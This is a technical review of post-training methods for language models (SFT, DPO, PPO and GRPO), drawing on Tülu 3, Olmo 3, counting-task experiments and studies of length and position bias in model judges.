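*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger recipe built on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Tülu 2 comparison. The team first tested preference methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT version of the new model.

One candidate was length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, $|y|$:

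$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{\Delta_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

In ordinary DPO, a long answer can build up a large log-ratio from many small changes. Here only the average change per token counts, which should reduce the learned preference for longer answers. The values of $\beta$ look much larger than usual because each log-ratio is divided by the answer's length. For two answers of 250 tokens, $\beta = 5$ has the same effect as 0.02 in ordinary DPO. Another candidate, SimPO, also averages over tokens but uses no reference model.

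| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model, and PPO and ordinary DPO scored almost the same as each other. But length-normalised DPO also had the most runs. Its best run made one pass over the data, and the same settings with three passes scored 53.4, almost four points lower. The single run of ordinary DPO used three passes and might have done better with fewer. The table therefore shows which configuration worked for this model, but it is much weaker evidence of which loss is better.

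UltraFeedback had added 4 to 5 points to Tülu 2, but most methods gained nothing from it here. With their own preference data, Lambert and colleagues later scored 1.8 points higher than with UltraFeedback on the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points higher on the 70-billion-parameter one. They suspect the gap was wider for the larger model because many of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the one being trained. The new data included some answers from Tülu 3's own SFT model, which gives DPO a little of what PPO gets from fresh samples, and tests showed that such answers improved DPO's results.

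Later in development, the team ran a more careful comparison of PPO and DPO. It trained a reward model on one version of its preference mixture and ran PPO on the same prompts, varying the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 and testing with and without learning-rate warmup. PPO's average score stayed slightly below DPO's.

PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time, not counting reward model training. Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model only once and did not tune it. They say that more tuning or computation could well have raised PPO's score. But they saw no reliable way to tell a good reward model from a poor one without running PPO on it, and each run took a lot of computation. They chose length-normalised DPO for the preference stage for these reasons.

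That was a sensible decision for a team with a limited budget, and it doesn't overturn the result for Tülu 2. DPO had benefited from months of work on its data and settings, while PPO received a single untuned reward model. Together, the two studies suggest that well-run DPO and well-run PPO differ by about a point on general tasks, a gap small enough that putting more effort into one method than the other could reverse it.

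### Scores from stage to stage

Tülu 3 reserved PPO for a final stage with verifiable rewards. The model answered math problems and requests with explicit constraints, and a program gave each answer 10 points if it was correct and 0 otherwise. Adding a reward model's scores to these points made the results worse. The table gives average scores after each stage.

| Tülu 3 model | SFT | After DPO | After PPO with verifiable rewards |
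|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO appears to account for nearly all of the improvement after SFT, but for the smallest model, 43% of DPO's gain came from one of the twelve benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.4 to 33.5. The GSM8K score rose from 76.2 to 84.3 with DPO and to 87.6 with PPO, while the safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 and then to 85.5. PPO, the last stage, helped mainly on the skills it rewarded, which make up only a small part of the average.

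*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied a similar recipe to the institute's own base models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it replaced PPO with GRPO in the last stage. This removed the need for a reward model, which Tülu 3 had used in that stage only to initialize PPO's value model.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in *Olmo 3*, with a modified GRPO in the last stage. Their Think models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their Instruct models answer directly. These are the results at 7 billion parameters. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

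| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

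DPO raised the Instruct model's MATH score by 14.5 points and lowered the Think model's by 2, though the Think model did gain in programming. For both models, a large share of the preference pairs combined an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting models, since the Think model had already learned to solve most MATH problems during SFT. The 14.5-point gain therefore applies only to the Instruct model at that point in its training.

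Between steps 750 and 2,300 of reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model rose from 89.0 to 93.8 on IFEval and from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2. In the long PPO run on Tülu 2, AlpacaEval had risen while IFEval fell. The rewards probably explain the reversal, since in both cases the benchmark that most resembled the reward kept improving. Tülu 2's reward came from a model of GPT-4's preferences, while Olmo 3 received much of its reward for solving problems correctly and obeying constraints.

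### What else changes between stages

These tables can't tell us how much each algorithm contributes, because every stage also introduces new data.

| Recipe | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 939,344 prompts with answers | 271,409 pairs | 29,946 prompts with automatic checks |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 2,268,468 examples | 200,000 pairs | 104,869 prompts with checks or a judge model |
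| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 2,152,112 examples | 259,922 pairs | 171,950 prompts with checks or a judge model |

The DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think included more than 33,000 prompts from sources that SFT had not used. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of 13 Olmo 3 models, notes that the Think model's SFT answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The chosen answers for DPO came from a new teacher, Qwen3 32B. A gain after DPO can thus reflect the new prompts, the new teacher or the use of rejected answers.

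The label "SFT" covers different training in different models. The Instruct model's SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT version, which had already been trained on more than two million reasoning examples. In a test during development, starting from that version raised scores by 3.3 points on average.

The team also chose each stage's model with the next stage in mind. For Instruct, it removed conversational pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the scores after DPO, particularly in mathematics, but made the answers shorter and led to a better model after reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that training capped answers at 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can do more within that limit. DPO's score in the stage table is therefore lower than DPO alone could have reached.

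### Two experiments inside Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues ran two smaller experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Think model that come closer to a fair test. In one, further SFT on the chosen answers from the DPO data lowered scores on all ten benchmarks, and the average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the full pairs raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. The new teacher alone therefore can't explain DPO's gain.

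The fall after SFT is odd, because Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The team attributes the fall to Qwen3 32B's answers being weaker than the ones the model had already imitated. That may be right, but a short extra round of SFT can also degrade a carefully tuned model, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The other experiment started from one SFT model and added DPO, reinforcement learning or both. Reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 steps.

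| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 74.8 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 77.9 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, close to the sum of 4.4, so the two stages mostly improved different skills. DPO improved programming more, while reinforcement learning improved instruction following more. Their gains overlapped on AIME 2025, where either one alone added about 5 points and using both added little more.

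The team evaluated each model only once. Based on its measurements of how much scores vary between repeated evaluations, a ten-benchmark average should have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 points. The differences between the models are larger than that, but scores could vary more between repeated training runs.

This experiment uses the same starting model but not the same data. DPO used pairs with answers from other models, while reinforcement learning used different prompts, and checks and a judge model scored the answers. The team also removed prompts that were too easy for the starting model, so the two reinforcement learning runs used somewhat different sets. The SFT model did about as well with the set filtered for the DPO model, so this difference between the two runs is unlikely to matter.

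Nobody has yet published a version of this experiment at Olmo 3's scale in which DPO and reinforcement learning use the same prompts and the same source of judgements. The compute required need not rule it out. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) repeated all three stages on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with more than 2.5 million examples, using 32 A100 GPUs. It did so to test methods for detecting training data, but a similar setup could train the models needed for this comparison.

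## Mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check the answers, as in the last stage of Tülu 3. This check, called a verifiable reward, replaces the learned reward model and makes it easier to compare methods on equal terms. In a closely matched experiment from 2026, GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than SFT trained on the model's own correct answers. SFT has done much better in studies that trained on answers from other sources, although in the strongest of these studies, many of the answers came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

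### What a check changes

An automatic answer check makes far fewer errors than a reward model on unfamiliar answers, so reinforcement learning has fewer errors to exploit. But a program that checks only the final number still gives full marks to a lucky guess and none to a sound solution that the length limit cuts off before it reaches that number.

A check also improves the data for SFT, because an answer that passes a good check is correct, not merely better than another answer. Researchers can have the model write many answers to each problem and use the correct ones as demonstrations. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with answers selected by the check instead of by a ranking. It can use the same prompts, check and number of samples as GRPO. GRPO then differs mainly in that it also trains on the wrong answers and draws new samples as the model changes.

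### GRPO against SFT on the model's own correct answers

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, using generated counting problems. A typical problem might ask for the multiples of 7 between 20 and 60, with the digits of each reversed, and then for the largest result (94). Chaudhry measured difficulty by having the base model try each problem eight times, and built three sets of training prompts:

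- easy: 100 problems that the model solved at least six times
- mixed: 33 easy problems, 33 of medium difficulty and 34 that it solved at most once
- curated: the 73 mixed problems that it solved at least once but not every time

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the supervised method, the base model generated 192 answers to each prompt before training began. GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight new answers to each of eight prompts per step, for a total of 19,200 samples on each of the easy, mixed and curated sets. The supervised method had the same number on the easy and mixed sets, but 14,016 on the curated set. The supervised method also had 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work.

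The table gives the share of 300 test problems solved, averaged over three seeds. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | SFT on correct answers (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 4.8 to 12.1 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 to 13.7 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 6.7 to 15.1 |

Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training, but of these three comparisons only the curated one, which has unequal samples, was planned. The other two have equal samples but came after the test results were known. Since all three leads are of similar size, neither the unequal samples nor the lack of planning is likely to explain the result.

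A more serious limitation is that the supervised method hardly improved on the base model, so GRPO's lead over it is about as large as GRPO's gain over the base model. The mix of answers is probably part of the reason. Hard prompts made up a third of the mixed set but produced only 595 of its 7,961 correct answers. When GRPO was trained on the same prompts, hard problems accounted for 85% of its gain. On the hard test problems, the base model scored 29%, the supervised models 23 to 30% and the GRPO models 41 to 58%. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of answers kept per prompt might narrow the gap.

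GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. When the model sampled its answers at random, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 42.5% to between 70 and 77%. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98 and the GRPO models solved about 96. Some of the single-attempt improvement may come from clearer formatting, because a reward for merely stating a final answer raised the single-attempt rate to 60.3%. On the main test, however, the model trained with that reward scored 63.7%, below the base model, and one trained with random rewards scored 47.7%.

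GRPO also made the answers longer, and any answer that reached the length limit counted as wrong. When Chaudhry counted every cut-off supervised answer as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of harder problems, 20 to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, too many for a useful comparison.

### What GRPO does with a wrong answer

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the check gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the advantages

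$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

It then multiplies each answer's SFT gradient by that answer's advantage. Chaudhry made one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and used no KL penalty, so no reference model affects the update. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, so the update reverses its SFT gradient and lowers its probability, much as DPO does with a rejected answer.

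| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO's weight on each correct answer | GRPO's weight on each wrong answer | Answers kept by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 8 |

When two of eight answers are correct, GRPO makes those two more likely and the other six less likely, while rejection sampling trains only on the two correct answers, with equal weight. When seven are correct, GRPO puts as much total weight on the single mistake as on all seven successes, while rejection sampling adds seven more examples of something the model can already do. When all eight are correct, GRPO makes no update, but rejection sampling still trains on all eight.

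If the lost probability moves to a different wrong answer, that answer is likely to appear in GRPO's next samples and receive a negative weight too. The correction is crude, though, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so any correct steps in a failed solution also become less likely.

GRPO also filters its data, since prompts on which all the answers agree have no effect. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes much of reinforcement learning's advantage to this kind of filtering and proposes filtering the SFT data instead. Chaudhry predicted that training on the curated prompts would close most of the gap between the supervised method and GRPO, but the supervised method scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed set. Running the same model on a different machine changed scores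 by up to 2.3 points, so curation may not have done harm, but it clearly didn't produce the predicted gain.

Newer samples recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points when Chaudhry ran three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the curated prompts, each using answers from the latest model. The remaining 7.7 points reflect everything else that differed, including the wrong answers, 300 refreshes of the samples instead of three, a higher learning rate and more samples. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong answers.

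Other evidence suggests that resampling more often could close more of the gap. Chaudhry cites two 2025 studies, one using about 860,000 prompts instead of 100, in which supervised methods that resampled at every iteration performed close to GRPO. However, in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model to simplify strings of symbols and found that reinforcement learning overtook rejection-sampling fine-tuning once the early gains had levelled off. DPO might have been an informative third method in Chaudhry's experiment, because it also uses wrong answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, DPO with fresh samples did as well as GRPO.

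### Structured output and tool calls

A low score after SFT leaves room for improvement, but GRPO can't always use it. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, a blog post from August 2026, reports a difficulty-controlled comparison on public data in which the model had to produce structured output. It concludes that for GRPO after SFT, "headroom alone is not enough". The advantage formula gives one possible reason. A problem that the model always gets wrong has the most headroom, but the sampled answers all earn zero, so the model learns nothing from them. This is Microsoft's account of its own experiment, so the finding needs independent support before it is treated as a general rule.

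SFT has done better on tool calling, where a model must choose an outside program and give it the right inputs. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with SFT, GRPO or both in sequence. SFT did best in 15 of 18 settings when training and test data came from the same source. When the sources differed, GRPO did best in 29 of 54 settings, but its average lead over SFT was less than a point. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) tested tool calls in several languages and also found strong results from SFT, with small further gains from reinforcement learning, mostly when the model had to use unfamiliar software.

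These results don't contradict the counting experiment if the demonstrations came from outside the model. A demonstration can show a correct call that the model would almost never write, whereas Chaudhry's supervised method could only repeat solutions the base model had already found.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known claim for reinforcement learning is that it generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning when the rules of a task change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and was then tested on using "left" and "right". The prompt always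 stated the current rule.

Starting from the same SFT checkpoint and using equal computation, one group of models continued with SFT and the other trained with PPO. A program that checked the answers provided the PPO rewards. The table shows the share of card games solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting model (%) | After more SFT (%) | After PPO (%) |
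|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Most of this contrast comes from SFT making the model worse. PPO's gains on the card game were only 3.0 and 3.5 points, and the model still failed about 85% of the games. PPO's gains were larger when the test changed the appearance of the task. When training used black cards and the test used red ones, success rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with PPO and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

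PPO also had an advantage because the model could revise its answer after the program responded. With the same computing budget, performance under the changed card rule improved by 0.5 points with one round of checking and by 6.0 points with ten. PPO failed entirely when Chu and colleagues applied it to the base model without SFT, because the answers were too disorganised to score. It also failed to restore performance under the changed rule when SFT had gone on too long.

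Later research supports that last finding. Researchers at the AI institute Mila conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restores abilities that SFT has weakened, and that it can't do so if the SFT stage was too short or too long. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between GRPO and SFT under closely matched settings, with SFT gaining more on the training task but losing more on others. However, the SFT settings were adapted from the best GRPO run and may have been too aggressive or too weak for SFT.

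### Changing the SFT data

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* repeated the card experiment with other models and found that much of the failure occurred because the models had learned to ignore the sentence stating the rule, which never changed during training. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained by SFT solved 71% of games under the training rule and none when the prompt said that face cards counted as 5. When the researchers kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the training rule, the model solved 68%, so it could still do the arithmetic.

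Varying the rule in the training prompts worked for some new rules but not for the one that Chu and colleagues had used. For that rule, the model also needed demonstrations with worked reasoning. The table gives the share of games solved when face cards count as 11, 12 and 13.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers only, varied prompts | 7 | 6 |
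| SFT with worked reasoning | 86 | 86 |
| SFT with worked reasoning, varied prompts | 89 | 89 |
| GRPO after a short SFT stage | 80 | 76 |

These scores somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best average on the test conditions. GRPO kept one clear lead, solving 37% of five-card games with the Llama model against 23% for the best SFT version. More importantly, the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3 8B model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. SFT reproduced the ability to cope with a new rule, but it did so from demonstrations that reinforcement learning had helped create.

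Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, because they also match the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and tested whether the gains carried over to twelve tasks in other areas. GRPO raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. The answers used for SFT came either from a larger model, Qwen3 14B, or from the model that GRPO had produced.

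| What the SFT data matched in the GRPO run | SFT examples | Results on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with one correct answer each | about 15,000 | Worse than GRPO |
| Prompts that GRPO had solved | about 10,000 | Better than the row above |
| Correct answers | about 39,000 | Slightly below GRPO |
| All answers, including wrong ones | about 138,000 | About equal to GRPO |

SFT on a mixture of the same size, with 90% of the answers from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3 14B, did better than GRPO. About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers in the largest sets were wrong, and SFT made them more likely, whereas GRPO makes wrong answers less likely. Hou and colleagues suggest that failed solutions still contain useful steps. They also found that larger sets included more of the rare solution methods, which the trained models used on other tasks.

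Their mathematical analysis supports a more limited conclusion. It considers a simple one-layer model and problems with $K$ possible methods. Reinforcement learning masters all of them. SFT is guaranteed to succeed only on methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, and it succeeds at most half the time on those with a share of $1/K$ or less. With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%, so at most four methods can reach the first. The analysis also favors reinforcement learning by giving it the exact probability of every correct answer instead of a few samples.

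Answer format may account for part of the difference in the experiments. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the GRPO model scored 45.7%, while SFT on one Qwen3 14B answer per prompt scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score much higher than 1.1%, so the SFT model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. Such a failure to follow instructions matters, but it is weak evidence about the model's ability to reason.

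Only a narrower version of the original claim holds. Continued SFT on answers without reasoning, under one fixed instruction, can destroy a model's ability to follow a new rule, and reinforcement learning avoids much of that damage. Better and larger datasets can make SFT equally robust. But the strongest replies to the claim used reinforcement learning to produce many of their demonstrations, so they don't show that the same result is possible without it. The two methods also work well in sequence. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some reported advantages over plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning came from bugs in the training code, and the plain sequence did best once researchers fixed them.

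### How far the results apply to human preferences

The counting experiment shows that GRPO can improve on filtered imitation even when reward-model errors play almost no part. The programming results of Xu and colleagues, where PPO learned from test cases, suggest the same for larger models. AlpacaFarm showed a similar gap between rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO with a learned reward. Penalising bad answers and refreshing the samples could plausibly help in RLHF for the same reasons.

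The size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to tasks scored by a reward model. If all eight answers to a prompt are equally good, a check gives them the same reward and GRPO makes no update. A reward model might instead give four of them 2.00 and the other four 2.02. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages −1 and +1, as large as if four answers were wrong and four were right. GRPO would then train on what may be only noise in the reward model.

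A model can also be optimised further against a check than against a reward model. Chaudhry used no KL penalty and still improved the model, whereas human ratings of InstructGPT were poor without one. Over-optimisation is much less of a risk with a check because a counting answer that passes late in training is as correct as one that passed at the start.

Swamy and colleagues attribute the value of reinforcement learning to judging being easier to learn than writing. That explanation doesn't apply here, because a program that checks sums doesn't have to learn how to judge them. Experiments that use such programs therefore can't show whether a reward model would learn to recognise a helpful or honest answer well enough for PPO to benefit.

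GRPO's lead of 8 to 11 points over SFT does not show how much PPO, the algorithm used in classic RLHF, would have gained on the same problems. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, including runs on mathematics and on long tasks with software tools. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of answers. GRPO caught up as the batches grew, but it needed larger batches on harder tasks.

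## How judges and answer length change the result

A program can't tell whether advice is useful or an email is well written, so most comparisons of SFT, DPO and PPO on such tasks report a win rate, which depends on the judge as well as the models. Judges often favour long answers and certain styles, and preference training tends to make a model write that way. A win rate can therefore overstate what DPO and PPO add to SFT. It can also overstate the value of SFT when the SFT model was trained on the judge's own answers.

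### From a prompt to a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 is a typical benchmark that uses a model as the judge. The tested model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The choice of test instructions can favour one method. A model trained on preference pairs about everyday requests tends to do well on a test of everyday requests, even if it has become worse at mathematics. The baseline's answers average 2,049 characters, so an SFT model that writes briefly is at a disadvantage if the judge favours long answers. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, varied the parts of a similar benchmark, ArenaHard, and found that the choice of baseline and the judge's instructions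 affected the results most.

The order of the two answers can also decide the winner. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared answers in both orders and picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of cases. Random mistakes alone can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time contradicts itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. Some judges must have been choosing by position, most clearly Gemma, which reversed its verdict 78.8% of the time.

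Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders keeps position bias from favouring one method, but the bias still pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a judge ignores the content on half the prompts and picks whichever answer comes first, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 55%. A weak judge can therefore hide a real difference between DPO and PPO.

Newer judges vary widely in how much an answer's position affects their verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on MT-Bench. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of wins for one position differed from 50% by only 0.2 percentage points, but with Qwen 3 8B it differed by 19.2. Qwen also gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent and still favor one position.

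The final tally doesn't include the reasons for each verdict, so a win for a tidier layout counts as much as a win for getting a fact right.

### How much of PPO's gain comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how far length alone could explain PPO's lead over SFT. They used Llama 7B and three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human preference labels), Stack (technical questions with labels based on votes) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels). On each dataset, they ran PPO once with a learned reward model and once with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens:

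$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length $L$. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators then compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

| Answers from | WebGPT: tokens | WebGPT: win rate (%) | Stack: tokens | Stack: win rate (%) | RLCD: tokens | RLCD: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 100 | 50 | 203 | 50 | 59 | 50 |
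| PPO, learned reward model | 230 | 58 | 257 | 58 | 94 | 63 |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 | 56 | 252 | 59 | 98 | 64 |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 | 53 | 248 | 58 | 163 | 51 |
| SFT, longest of eight answers | 141 | 48 | 249 | 57 | 117 | 52 |

PPO with a length-only reward gained 6 points on WebGPT, compared with 8 for standard PPO, and matched standard PPO's gains on the other two datasets. With 500 prompts, the random error is about 2 points, so the two versions of PPO were practically tied.

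For two of the datasets, the last row of the table shows that the judges did not simply reward longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers was longer than the average answer from length-only PPO, yet it won only 48% of comparisons. Training with the length reward must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers. The lower win rates without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD fit this explanation. The experiment is stronger evidence against these reward models, which added almost nothing beyond rewarding length, than against PPO.

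In a second analysis, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much PPO raised the reward score within each band. Gains within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from longer answers.

The preference labels only mildly favoured longer answers, which were preferred in 56% of the WebGPT pairs, 60% of those in Stack and 63% of those in RLCD. The reward models exaggerated this tendency, and on WebGPT their scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the team balanced the Stack pairs by length before training the reward model, PPO's answers became shorter than the SFT model's and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On RLCD, however, balancing made PPO worse. PPO can improve answers without lengthening them, but only if the reward model can learn something other than length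 from the preference data. Training for harmlessness did not lengthen answers either, probably because refusals are short.

DPO made answers longer on all three datasets, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD, but PPO lengthened them more in each case. A judge that favours length could therefore exaggerate PPO's lead over both DPO and SFT. The same concern applies to AlpacaFarm, where PPO's answers were more than twice as long as the SFT model's.

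### Correcting a win rate for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the correction behind the "length-controlled" scores that many studies now report. It estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. The first step is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\big(d/s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

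Here $\theta$ is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline, $d$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function makes the effect of extra length level off gradually. The last term allows for the difficulty of each instruction. The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

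Take an invented case in which a DPO model beats an SFT model 60% of the time, and treat all prompts as alike. The log-odds are $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. Suppose that DPO's answers are one standard deviation longer and that $\phi = 0.33$. Length then contributes $0.33 \times \tanh(1) = 0.25$, and the corrected win rate is

$$\sigma(0.405 - 0.25) = \sigma(0.155) = 53.9\%$$

DPO's margin above 50% shrinks from 10 points to about 4. If length had contributed 0.5 instead, DPO's corrected rate would be 47.6%, and the SFT model would be ahead.

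In the real benchmark, the correction made scores depend much less on whether the prompt asked for long or short answers. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. With it, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with the human votes in Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

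Openly released models trained with preference methods lost the most places. One Mistral model, which was trained with DPO and also used best-of-16 sampling, averaged 2,616 characters per answer. It fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained twenty places. Dubois and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with developers exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers, but they could not test this directly.

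The length correction can itself inflate a win rate. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the good ones intact, the plain win rate was 3.7%, but the simple regression raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the bad results to short length. Restricting the length coefficient lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain rate.

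### Is length part of quality?

A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, in which case removing the effect of length also removes a real improvement. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of needless wordiness, describes earlier research that split the win rate into a part that does not depend on length and a part that reflects the amount of information. In that analysis, longer answers won mainly because they contained more information.

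Some judges can distinguish information from padding. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave lower scores to answers with added filler but still rated complete answers above truncated ones. The Gemini and Llama judges tended to rate longer answers higher regardless of content.

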